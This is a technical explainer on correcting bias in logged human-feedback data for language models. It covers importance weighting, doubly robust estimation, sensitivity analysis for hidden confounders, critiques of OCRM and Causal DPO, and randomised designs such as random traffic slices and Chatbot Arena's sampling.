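If an analyst knows how likely the old model was to show each answer, they can correct the log by giving more weight to answers it was unlikely to show. This method comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses data logged under one policy to estimate how well another would perform. It works well when a system chooses among a few actions and records what it based each choice on. It is much harder to use with language models, which choose among an enormous number of possible texts.

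### Inverse-propensity and doubly robust estimates

Each record in a log contains a rating r, a response y and a context x, which stands for the prompt and anything else the logging policy could read. The inverse-propensity estimate of the target policy's average rating is

average of w × r, where w = π_target(y | x) / π_log(y | x)

Here π_target and π_log are the probabilities of the response under the target and logging policies, and w is the importance weight. If the target policy is three times as likely as the logging policy to write a response, that response's rating counts three times.

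The estimate is unbiased if three conditions hold. First, the formula must use the logging policy's true probabilities, and x must include every confounder. Second, the logging policy must have had some chance of producing every response that the target policy might produce. Third, either every response must have a rating, or the propensity must include the chance that users leave one.

In the earlier example of experts and novices, the old model gave detailed answers to 80% of the experts and 20% of the novices. For a policy that gives everyone a detailed answer, each expert who got one has a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and each novice has a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5. The 640 approvals from experts and 80 from novices then count as 800 + 400 = 1,200 approvals among 2,000 users, or 60%. For brief answers, experts have a weight of 5 and novices 1.25, so the 170 approvals from experts and 360 from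 novices count as 850 + 450 = 1,300, or 65%. Weighting therefore reverses the misleading result in the raw log, where detailed answers led 72% to 53%.

The alternative to weighting, called the direct method, is to have a reward model predict the rating of each response the target policy would write, and average the predictions. Any error in the reward model carries over into the estimate. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) points out that ordinary RLHF depends on predictions in the same way.

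A doubly robust estimate starts with the direct method and uses the weighted ratings to correct it:

average prediction for the target policy's responses + average of w × (r − predicted rating)

Suppose a crude reward model predicts 70% approval for every detailed answer. Among the 800 experts who got a detailed answer, 80 more approved than predicted, and among the 200 novices who got one, 60 fewer did. Weighting these errors by 1.25 and 5 gives 100 − 300 = −200 approvals among 2,000 users, or −10 percentage points. This correction lowers the estimate from 70% to 60%, the true rate. The table gives the estimate for detailed answers when the propensities, the reward model or both are wrong.

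| | Correct propensities (80% and 20%) | Wrong propensities (50% for everyone) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reward model (80% for experts, 40% for novices) | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong reward model (70% for everyone) | 60% | 72% |

Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because it is right if either the propensities or the reward model is right. But if the log omits the user profiles, both are wrong, and the estimate is no better than one taken from the raw log.

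### Why the weights explode for text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences between two models multiply. If the new model makes each token 1.05 times as likely as the old one did, a 200-token answer has a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A preference compares two answers, so its weight is the product of both answers' weights, or about 300 million for two such answers.

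The effective sample size shows how much information is left after weighting:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of records when all the weights are the same. The 1,000 detailed answers in the example have an effective sample size of 640, so weighting effectively discards about a third of the data. But if one text among 1,000 has a weight of 17,000 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 1.1, and the estimate depends almost entirely on one person's rating.

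In practice, some tokens become more likely and others less likely, so the ratios partly cancel out. Suppose the log ratios vary independently across tokens with a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts about two thirds of the ratios between 0.90 and 1.11. Under a standard approximation, the effective sample size is then 14% of the actual number for single 200-token answers and 2% for pairs. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons would have an effective sample size of about 180.

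A language model gives every text a probability above zero, so overlap holds in theory. But a text with a probability of one in 10⁵⁰ will never appear in a log, and filters remove some texts entirely. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) advises developers to check how well old data cover a new policy and to collect more before deployment if coverage is poor.

For text, the weights can fail even the simple check that they average 1. *Advantage Matching* (2026), which trains language models on mathematics and code, reports whole-response weights whose averages differ from 1. It attributes this to a mismatch between the model in training and the one that sampled the responses. The average can also be wrong in a finite sample if the sample misses a few very rare responses with huge weights.

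Some methods keep the weights small by using only the ratio for the current token. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the exact correction, which also requires the ratio for all the preceding text. Ignoring the earlier text makes training more stable but leaves part of the mismatch uncorrected, and that part grows with response length.

Capping the weights involves a similar trade-off. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) tested caps on a retrieval system that learned from logged sessions. Higher caps preserved more of the correction but made training noisier, and a cap of 0.5 gave the best balance. Training without weights gave worse results on three estimates of the system's value, though all three were calculated from logged data.

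A developer could also weight by a feature of the answer instead of its exact words, as in the example of detailed and brief answers. The weights would stay small because the old model used both styles often. This method assumes that any other differences between the two models' answers don't affect ratings, or that the analyst has accounted for them.

### When the log omits a confounder

Knowing the probabilities does not help if they depended on something the log omits. Without the user profiles, an analyst can only count how often each style appeared. Half of the answers were detailed, so each detailed answer gets a weight of 2, and the estimated approval is 720 × 2 / 2,000 = 72%, the same as in the raw log.

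Jeunen and London's formula for this bias multiplies each rating by the weight the analyst used minus the correct weight, then averages the results. In the example, the 640 approvals from experts count 2 instead of 1.25, and the 80 approvals from novices count 2 instead of 5. The bias is (640 × 0.75 − 80 × 3) / 2,000, or 12 percentage points.

The average weight still equals 1, as Jeunen and London proved it would, because the 1,000 detailed answers have a weight of 2 and the 1,000 brief ones have a weight of 0. The counted propensities are right on average across users, even though they are wrong for every individual. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common way to make estimates less noisy, does not remove the bias. The correct weights depend on the missing profiles, so the analyst can't calculate the bias from this log.

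The analyst can still ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. This is called a sensitivity analysis. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use a model in which the hidden confounder can multiply or divide the odds of getting an answer by at most Γ. If the log implies a propensity of p, the correct inverse propensity for any one user lies between

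1 + (1/p − 1) / Γ and 1 + Γ(1/p − 1)

With p = 0.5 and Γ = 2, each weight lies between 1.5 and 3. Approval for detailed answers is at its lowest possible value when the 280 users who disapproved get the highest weight, 3. They then represent 840 of the 2,000 users, and the other 1,160, or 58%, approve. Approval for brief answers is at its highest possible value when the 470 users who disapproved get the lowest weight, 1.5. They then represent 705 users, and the other 1,295, or 65%, approve.

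| Γ | Possible chance of a detailed answer for any one user | Approval if everyone got a detailed answer | Approval if everyone got a brief answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounder) | 50% | 72% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 40–60% | 65–77% | 44–61% |
| 2 | 33–67% | 58–79% | 40–65% |
| 4 | 20–80% | 45–83% | 33–71% |

At Γ = 1.5, detailed answers still come out ahead in the worst case. The ranges begin to overlap at Γ ≈ 1.7, where the confounder could raise some users' chance of a detailed answer to 63% and lower others' to 37%. In the example, the profiles moved these chances to 80% and 20%, which corresponds to Γ = 4. An analyst who allowed for that much confounding would have correctly concluded that the log can't show which style is better.

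These ranges don't include sampling error, and collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't narrow them. They also depend on a value of Γ that isn't in the log. In medicine, analysts ask doctors how much unrecorded information influences their decisions. A developer who still has the old model could run it on the same prompts with different profiles and measure how often it gives detailed answers. That would give a realistic Γ for profiles, but not for confounders the developer hasn't thought of.

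### One decision or many

A weak confounder can cause a large bias if it affects every decision in a chat. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical example that can be restated as a chat. Half of the users are in a good mood, which the log does not record, and will approve of the chat whatever happens. The other half will disapprove. For each reply, the assistant chooses a playful tone 55% of the time if the user is in a good mood and 45% of the time otherwise.

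Among chats with ten playful replies in a row, 88% of the users are in a good mood. Off-policy evaluation would therefore estimate 88% approval for an assistant that is always playful and 12% for one that never is. True approval is 50% for both, because tone doesn't affect it. With 20 replies in a row instead of ten, the estimates would be 98% and 2%.

Namkoong and colleagues define Γ as the largest ratio between two people's odds of getting the same action, given the same recorded history. In this chat, Γ is about 1.5. Among chats in which every reply is playful, the odds that a user is in a good mood are Γ^(T/2) after T replies, so they grow exponentially with the length of the chat. Kallus and Zhou's Γ instead compares each person's odds with the odds in the log. The experts and novices have a Γ of 4 on Kallus and Zhou's scale and would have a Γ of 16 on Namkoong and colleagues' scale.

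If the confounder affects only one decision, the possible bias is much smaller. Namkoong and colleagues simulated the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Unrecorded illnesses influenced whether patients got antibiotics on arrival, but not their later treatment. The simulated confounding had a Γ of 5, and their bounds correctly ranked a policy with early antibiotics above one without them until Γ reached 5.6. A simpler method, which scales every weight by the worst possible factor, supported this ranking only up to a Γ of 1.75.

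*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises these results and adds that the bounds stop being informative at a Γ of about 1.5 when a confounder can affect every decision. In feedback data, an unlogged profile can influence every reply, whereas a router that uses unlogged information to choose a model at the start of a chat makes only one confounded decision. Ratings of first answers are therefore easier to bound than ratings of whole chats.

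Kallus and Zhou show that useful bounds are possible even for an endless series of decisions if earlier actions do not influence the confounder. A user's occupation would meet this condition, but mood would not, since an annoying reply can change it. Kallus and Zhou warn that an analyst may have to be "exponentially conservative" if earlier actions can influence the confounder.

Work from 2026 extends these methods to continuous treatments, such as the length of an answer. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) constructs two models with the same confounding, where a treatment level of zero is the best choice in one and the worst in the other. Some methods narrow the possibilities by assuming a limit on how fast the average outcome can change with the treatment. For feedback data, an analyst might assume that 200-word and 210-word answers get similar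 approval.

Liao and colleagues use additional kinds of data to get a single estimate instead of a range. One is an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through its effect on the action. For example, if a server sometimes switched users to another model because it was overloaded, the overload might be an instrument. Another is a proxy, a variable that carries information about the hidden confounder. Their method can combine several datasets when no single one contains all the required data. Numerical experiments supported the method, but it relies on strong assumptions about how the instruments and proxies relate to the confounder, and nobody has shown that ordinary feedback logs meet them.

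### Reweighting the comparisons behind a reward model

Because accuracy falls across model versions, another possible use for importance weights is to retrain the reward model as if the new policy had written the old answers. Ackermann and colleagues call their version Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM).

Let π_old be the policy that wrote the rated responses and π_new the current policy. If π_old writes two responses to a prompt, the probability of a comparison in which A beats B is proportional to

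P(x) × π_old(A | x) × π_old(B | x) × P(A preferred to B)

For π_new, only the two middle terms change. The prompt and preference terms therefore cancel out of the ratio, leaving the weight

w = [π_new(A | x) × π_new(B | x)] / [π_old(A | x) × π_old(B | x)]

Multiplying each comparison's loss by its weight w gives, on average, the loss the reward model would have on the new policy's answers. A reward model that cannot fit all the preferences, when trained on this weighted loss, will fit best on the kinds of answers the new policy writes.

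The preference term cancels only if people would judge a given pair the same way under both policies. If a confounder has distorted the logged preference rates, OCRM will reproduce the distorted rates with different weights.

Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted reward model approaches the best possible one for the new policy as the number of comparisons grows. But their bound on the error is proportional to the largest weight. If the largest weight is 10, the developer typically needs about 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. With weights in the millions, the guarantee has no practical value.

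The first test of OCRM used the full weights on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model of only four hidden units. Ordinary training improved the policy and then stalled, while OCRM brought it close to the best possible policy in three rounds. This shows the weighting can work as intended when the weights are manageable and the reward model is too simple.

For the language model experiments, a fine-tuned model wrote about 278,000 pairs of responses, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled them in place of human raters. OCRM trained a policy for 100,000 samples, calculated the weights, retrained its own reward model on the same pairs and continued training the policy. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model preferred the policy's answers to reference answers.

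| Policy and task | Standard training | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

OCRM outperformed standard reinforcement learning in every case, with larger gains on summaries than on chat. The first row averages three runs, and the others each report a single run. The gain for Pythia 2.8B is partly due to a weak baseline, since direct preference optimization reached 64.8%. When GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the labels and judged the results, three rounds of OCRM raised the win rate for summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%.

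### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

Besides reweighting old feedback, OCRM makes two other changes at the start of each new round. RLHF normally penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point, but OCRM resets that reference point to the current policy. It also resets the value function, a network that predicts the policy's future reward. Ackermann and colleagues tested these two changes separately in single runs with Pythia 1B.

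| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.6% |
| With the value function reset | 60.0% |
| With the new reference point for the penalty | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% |

Changing the reference point, while keeping the first reward model and using no importance weights, produced 7.9 of the 12.1 percentage points gained by three rounds of OCRM. The remaining gain was 4.2 points after three rounds, but only 1.1 after two. In the main experiment, the standard deviation across three runs was between 1.7 and 2.9 points, so a difference of 1.1 points could easily be due to chance.

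The weights barely changed how much each comparison counted. To reduce variance, Ackermann and colleagues divided the probability under the new policy by the probability under a mixture of 90% old policy and 10% new policy, which limits the ratio to 10. They then raised the ratio to the power 0.001, so the largest possible weight is 10^0.001, or 1.0023. A comparison that is 300 million times more likely under the new policy than the old one counts only 0.23% more than it would without weighting, and one that is a billion times less likely still counts 98% as much.

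A weight can fall further if the policy has moved very far from its starting point, but a comparison would have to be about 10⁴⁶ times less likely under the new policy for its weight to reach 0.9. Even if half of the comparisons had a weight of 0.9 and the rest had a weight of 1, the effective sample size would be 99.7% of the original, because the method avoids exploding weights by barely reweighting the data.

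The appendix compares the power of 0.001 to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios. But for a pair of 106-token answers, the geometric mean would require a power of 1/212, or almost 0.005, which is a considerably stronger correction.

The appendix also reports tests of stronger weights, using two rounds and no mixture. Powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for standard training. At a power of 0.03, a ratio of 300 million becomes a weight of about 1.8, so the reweighting was no longer negligible. But stronger weights did not consistently raise the win rate, and the differences between settings were as large as the gain not explained by the new reference point.

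Retraining could help even without weights, because a second reward model trained on the same comparisons may not share the errors that the policy has learned to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues did not retrain the reward model with every weight set to 1, which would have tested this. Their results therefore show that the whole procedure improves on standard training, but not that importance weighting is responsible.

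Moving the reference point also weakens the penalty, so they tested whether that alone explained the gain. Standard training with weaker penalties helped but didn't match OCRM, so the weaker penalty doesn't explain the whole gain. The theory calls for a new reward model after every policy update, but in practice retraining more often gave worse final results, perhaps because the value function needed time to recover after each reset.

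Using OCRM on real feedback would also require the old model's probability for every rated response. For a dataset like Llama 3's, which combines answers from several models over six rounds, that means probabilities from each model. An earlier method, Weighted Preference Optimization, needs only the new model's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues show that this correction is valid only if the old model was equally likely to write every response, which is not true of any useful language model.

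### Which confounders must the data record?

OCRM does not adjust for confounders, but two other methods use causal inference to do so during training. The first is doubly robust causal preference optimization (DR-CPO), which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024. It learns from ratings of single texts instead of comparisons and trains a language model to maximise the doubly robust estimate of its average rating.

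If the developer randomly assigns texts to readers, the propensities are known and DR-CPO does not require data on any confounders. Its reward model can be trained on confounded data, because the randomised ratings correct its errors on average. Without random assignment, the reward model has to account for every confounder, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that developers rarely know all the confounders in text data.

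In one experiment, Lin and colleagues used data from a study in which people read randomly assembled texts about the protests in Hong Kong, then rated their support for US involvement from 0 to 100. To simulate severe confounding, the researchers reversed the sign of every rating used to train the reward model, so that 60 became −60. The weighted part of DR-CPO kept the original ratings. A method that relied only on the reward model became significantly worse, but DR-CPO did not.

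This is encouraging evidence that a set of randomised ratings can protect against a very bad reward model. But the experiment reversed every rating, whereas the error from confounding depends on who saw which text. The experiment also does not show how well DR-CPO works without randomised data. On the original Hong Kong ratings, a simpler version that used only the weights did better, probably because the reward model predicted these ratings poorly.

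The proof behind DR-CPO also assumes that either the weights use the true probabilities or the reward model is correct. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues replaced the known probabilities with estimates from a fine-tuned language model. The estimates worked better but weaken the guarantee.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extends double robustness to comparisons. As data grows, its method converges on the right answer if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. It can therefore handle preferences that the Bradley-Terry model does not fit. This protects against misspecification, which is a different problem from a hidden confounder.

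Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, adjust for confounders in direct preference optimization (DPO). Their method, Causal DPO, requires the data to record every confounder. For each value u of the confounder, it is meant to estimate the preference rate separately, then average the rates according to how common each value is:

adjusted preference rate = sum over u of P(A preferred to B | x, u) × P(u)

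For HH-RLHF, u is whether the rater's task was about helpfulness or harmlessness. For the Stanford Human Preferences dataset of Reddit answers, u is one of 18 communities. Le and colleagues add u to the prompt so that the model can take it into account.

However, the published algorithm draws values of u at random instead of using the value recorded for each comparison. It adds each random value to the prompt and trains on the same preference label every time, which undermines the adjustment. In the earlier comparison example, experts chose the detailed answer 70% of the time and novices 30%, but 800 of the 1,000 raters were experts, so detailed answers won 62% of the time. With the recorded values, a model could learn each group's rate, and the average for equally large groups would be the correct 50%. With random values, the "expert" and "novice" prompts come with the same mixture of labels,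 so the model learns 62% for each and the average is still 62%.

Le and colleagues report improvements over ordinary DPO in most of their tests, but the tests do not show that the method removed confounding. They measured accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same datasets, which would contain the same confounding. For the smallest model, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 64.5% on the Reddit data but only from 57.4% to 58.2% on HH-RLHF. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the test set had 256 comparisons and that the HH-RLHF improvement amounts to two of them.

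They also had a larger language model compare the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the datasets. Causal DPO's win rate was 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO's in five of six cases. In the sixth, with Qwen 2.5 3B on HH-RLHF, it was 0.7 points lower.

| Method | What it needs | Confounders the data must record |
|---|---|---|
| OCRM | The old model's probability for every rated response | It adjusts for none, so raters' choices must already be unconfounded |
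| DR-CPO | Either correct propensities or a correct reward model | None if readers get texts at random, otherwise all of them |
| Causal DPO | The value of each confounder for every comparison | All of them |

A corrected version of Causal DPO could train on the recorded value of u and average over all the values afterwards. It would still be limited by the lack of overlap in HH-RLHF, where nobody judged the answers to provocative prompts for helpfulness. Reweighting can't supply those judgements, because a weight only changes how much an existing rating counts.

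## How can new feedback be collected so that the bias can be measured?

Reweighting requires knowing why each answer was shown and who rated it, which old logs often don't record. A developer who is still collecting feedback can choose some of the answers or raters at random and record the probabilities used. The difference between the randomised ratings and the ordinary ones then shows how large the bias is.

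| Design | What the developer does | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Random slice of traffic | Draws the version or style at random for a few users | The effect of the version on ratings, and the bias in the ordinary log |
| Crossed re-rating | Has today's raters judge both old and new answers | How much of a change comes from the raters and how much from the answers |
| One-feature pairs | Shows raters two answers that differ in one respect | The effect of that feature on people's choices |
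| Random continuation | Continues a chat with either of two responses at random | Preferences at each turn, with a history that favours neither model |

### A random slice of traffic

In the earlier example of experts and novices, the old model chose the style of each answer from the user's profile, and the log showed 72% approval for detailed answers and 53% for brief ones. Suppose the developer now chooses the style of 2% of answers by a coin flip, and every user who receives one of these answers rates it. Approval for these answers will be close to the true rates of 60% for detailed answers and 65% for brief ones. Comparing these rates with the ordinary log shows that the log overstates approval by 12 points for detailed answers and understates it by 12 points for brief ones. The developer can measure these errors without knowing that profiles caused them.

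Random assignment has to override the router and any other rule that normally picks the answer. A recommender can show a random item from its catalogue, but random text would be useless, so the developer of a language model has to randomise between model versions or length instructions. If a safety filter then replaces an answer, the analyst should still count that user in the group they were randomly assigned to.

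A developer can assign versions with unequal probabilities. For example, a new version might get 50% of casual chats but only 5% of medical questions. The analyst then has to use the logged probability to weight each rating, because the type of question would otherwise confound the comparison. Counts of how often each version appeared can't replace the logged probabilities, because Jeunen and London showed that using counts can hide a confounder.

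### Songs, coats and videos

Recommender systems provide the best evidence of what a random slice can reveal. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) studied a Yahoo! internet radio service whose users could rate songs as they played. In 2006, participants also rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. The resulting dataset, Yahoo! R3, combines 15,400 users' ratings of songs they chose to rate with ratings of randomly drawn songs from 5,400 of those users, each of whom had already rated at least ten of the 1,000 songs by choice.

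High ratings were far less common for the random songs. Marlin and colleagues estimated that a user's rating had a 22.5% chance of appearing in the ordinary log if the user would give the song five stars, but only a 1.4% chance if they would give it one star. In a survey, 78% of users said they "very often" rated songs they hated when they heard them, so much of the gap probably came from what the station played, which users could influence, rather than from their decision to rate.

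Users seem to have applied the same standards in both settings. About 1,700 of the random ratings were for songs that the same person had already rated during normal listening, and the two sets of ratings agreed well.

A model trained on the self-chosen ratings missed the ratings of random songs by 1.21 stars on average. Adding the estimated chances of a rating reduced the error to 0.71 stars. Those estimates used ratings of random songs from only 400 other participants. When the model learned the chances itself, starting from these estimates, it predicted better than the uncorrected model, but its error was still far above 0.71 stars. Making the uncorrected model more flexible improved its fit to the self-chosen ratings and slightly worsened its predictions for random songs.

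Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, used importance weights on the same data. They calculated the propensities with Bayes' rule:

P(rated | r stars) = P(r stars | rated) × P(rated) / P(r stars)

The ordinary log supplies the first two terms on the right, but the last requires random ratings. Schnabel and colleagues used about 2,700 random ratings to estimate it, and weighting reduced the mean squared error on the remaining random ratings from 1.89 to 0.99.

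They also built a second dataset, Coat, by asking 290 online workers to shop for a coat and then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. For Coat, they estimated propensities from characteristics such as age and coat type, without using the random ratings, and the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that using random ratings caused the larger drop in error on the first dataset.

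A developer could apply the same formula to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose users rate 1% of answers and 60% of those ratings are thumbs-up, but 75% of a random sample of surveyed users say they are satisfied. Satisfied users then rate 0.6 × 1% / 0.75 = 0.8% of answers, and dissatisfied users rate 0.4 × 1% / 0.25 = 1.6%. The Cisco method required assumptions about these response rates. The rates may differ between long and short answers, so the developer would need to estimate them separately for each.

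*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that random exposure can work on a large commercial product. For about two weeks, the Chinese video app Kuaishou occasionally replaced a recommended video with a random one from a pool of 7,583. The dataset contains 1,186,059 of these replacements and 12 kinds of reaction, from likes to viewing time. Kuaishou did not tell users about the experiment and, for commercial reasons, withheld the probability of a replacement.

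KuaiRand also shows how selection can return after randomisation. Gao and colleagues kept only users who had seen at least ten random videos, which left 27,285 of more than 200,000. Heavy users of the app were more likely to reach ten, so the reactions may not represent those of occasional users.

### How many ratings does it take?

For two groups with approval rates p and q, a standard approximation is

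ratings per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For approval rates of 60% and 65%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470 ratings per group. If users rate one answer in a hundred, the developer must show 147,000 answers per group. If both groups share a slice with 1% of traffic, collecting these ratings would take about 29 million answers across all traffic.

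Smaller differences require many more ratings. Telling 60% from 62.5% takes about 6,000 ratings per group, or 600,000 displayed answers. The formula also assumes that ratings are independent, so the developer needs more ratings if each user is assigned to one version and rates several answers.

Even when the answers are randomised, users still choose whether to rate them. Randomly selecting which users to ask for a rating can help. If 30% of those asked reply, 4,900 displayed answers per group are enough. But if 60% of those who reply approve, true approval could still be anywhere from 18% to 88%, depending on how the other 70% would have rated the answers. Paid raters would judge nearly every answer they were sent, though they lack the user's reason for asking the original question.

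### Chatbot Arena's lottery

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models chosen by the site, and vote. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that shows each pair of models with a known probability and divides each vote by that probability. A vote on a pair with a 1% chance of appearing therefore counts four times as much as a vote on a pair with a 4% chance.

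This lets the site show some pairs more often without biasing the ranking. Chiang and colleagues favoured pairs for which another vote would reduce the uncertainty most. In a simulation based on about 214,000 real votes, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates as precisely as random pairing did with 6,800. The difference was much smaller for the models' overall scores, which needed 16,400 votes instead of 17,200.

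Although the models are chosen at random, the voters are not, and Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. Voters can also miss errors. In a random sample of comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Llama 2 13B, voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo 81% of the time, while two graduate students who checked the facts preferred it 87% and 89% of the time.

A year later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the site was not following its own sampling method. Some models from OpenAI and Google had appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, ten times the highest rate for some other developers. The site had also silently removed 205 of 243 public models, while officially listing only 47 as retired. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

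Weighting can correct for unequal sampling, although scores for rarely shown models will be less precise. It can't correct for a removed model, because that model has no chance of being sampled and all its votes come from earlier prompts and voters.

Weighting also can't correct for selective publication. Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test many private variants and withdraw the scores they didn't like, and that Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants each had a score with a standard error of 5 points, the best score would be about 10 points too high on average, even if every vote came from a random pairing.

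### Old answers, new raters

The accuracy of Meta's September reward model fell from about 72% on its own batch to about 57% on later ones. A change in either the answers or the raters could explain the drop. To separate these two effects, the developer can have today's raters judge both the old pairs and the new ones. In this table, the 66% is invented and the other figures are close to Meta's.

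| Accuracy of the September reward model | September answers | December answers |
|---|---|---|
| September raters | 72% | Not observed |
| December raters | 66% | 57% |

The answers are the same down the first column, so the 6-point fall from 72% to 66% comes from the change in raters. The raters are the same across the bottom row, so the further 9-point fall from 66% to 57% comes from the change in answers.

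This split depends on the order of the steps. The developer could estimate the missing figure by asking the original raters to apply the old guidelines to the December answers. If accuracy there were 65%, changed answers would account for 7 points and changed raters for 8. The two splits can differ if, for example, a new guideline concerns images and only the December answers contain them.

The prompts may have changed along with the answers. To separate the two effects, the developer can have the December version answer the September prompts and add a column for the results. The old pairs must not have been in the reward model's training data, and raters should see old and new pairs mixed together without knowing which are which. Distinguishing 72% from 66% takes roughly 930 pairs per cell by the same formula, possibly fewer, since both groups of raters judge the same September pairs.

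The closest published test is *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters could choose a winner, declare a tie or mark both answers as bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs with enough votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

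People's choices between two answers were steadier. Among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend, although it had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes. The rise in "both are bad" votes also appeared when Chen and colleagues compared votes from the same internet address over time, so new voters can't explain all of it. Harder prompts might explain some of it, because people kept writing new prompts. Controlling for language, topic and difficulty barely changed the upward trend, but the log doesn't contain the prompts themselves.

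A developer who pools thumbs-up ratings from several years may therefore be mixing different standards, while comparisons are probably safer to pool. The result also makes a change in the raters a somewhat less likely explanation for Meta's drop in accuracy, because that drop concerned comparisons. However, Meta's annotators were doing a different job, and their instructions partly changed.

Developers can also use unchanged models to correct the drift. For each of 18 models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They suggest that a fixed set of prompts and answers would be an even stricter reference. A developer could build one by including the same few hundred saved answers in every batch of ratings.

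### Pairs that differ in one feature

A random slice can show that people prefer one version to another, but the versions may differ in length, tone and accuracy at once. To measure the effect of one feature, the developer can show randomly chosen raters two answers that differ only in that feature. Tests with such pairs have found reward models that give higher scores to jargon and vagueness, which people do not prefer.

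Changing two features in the same experiment shows how raters trade one against the other. For each prompt, the developer prepares an accurate and an inaccurate answer, each in a short and a long version. Suppose raters choose the accurate answer 80% of the time when length is equal, and the longer answer 60% of the time when accuracy is equal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to score gaps of 1.39 and 0.41. If the two effects add up, the accurate short answer should score 0.98 higher than the inaccurate long one and be chosen 73% of the time.

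Raters might choose it only 60% of the time, perhaps because errors are harder to spot in a long answer. A reward model with fixed weights for accuracy and length would then be unable to fit all three results, and the developer would discover that the model is misspecified before training a policy on it.

Distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split takes about 780 comparisons, so testing ten features separately would take about 7,800. The result applies only to the kinds of prompts tested, and only if the rewriting changed nothing else that raters care about.

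### Chats continued at random

Meta's side-by-side tests, described earlier, continued each chat with a randomly chosen response. If the annotator's preferred response had always continued the chat, the model preferred more often would have written most of the history, and its next reply might have fitted that history better than the other model's.

Nie and colleagues report that, before the public launch, annotators in these tests preferred each new version to the previous one in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. The reward model's win rates for the new versions were higher, at 53.6% to 57.6%. This suggests that it overestimated the improvements, although the reward model and the annotators may not have judged the same conversations. Small human preferences also take many comparisons to distinguish from an even split, about 3,100 for 52.5% and about 490,000 for 50.2%.

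Random continuation measures preferences in chats that mix replies from different models, whereas one model normally writes the whole chat for real users. After five replies, the new model has written every reply in only one chat out of 32. A developer with 3,200 chats would have about 100 for studying how the new model follows up on its own replies.

One solution is to choose the model for the first reply at random and then keep the same model with 80% probability at each later turn. The new model would then write all five replies in about 20% of chats, or 655 out of 3,200, and the developer could still weight every history by its known probability. Assigning each user one model for the entire chat, as an A/B test does, is a simpler way to learn whether people enjoy the whole conversation more with the new model.

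### Harm, rare prompts and missing features

Randomised tests give some people worse answers. If one group has 60% approval instead of 65%, showing that group 147,000 answers produces about 7,350 more unsatisfying ones. That may be acceptable for a difference in length, but not for medical advice that the developer already suspects is worse. Leaving such prompts out protects users, but the test then provides no data on those prompts. Lowering the probability of showing the worse version also limits the harm, but the test must run longer.

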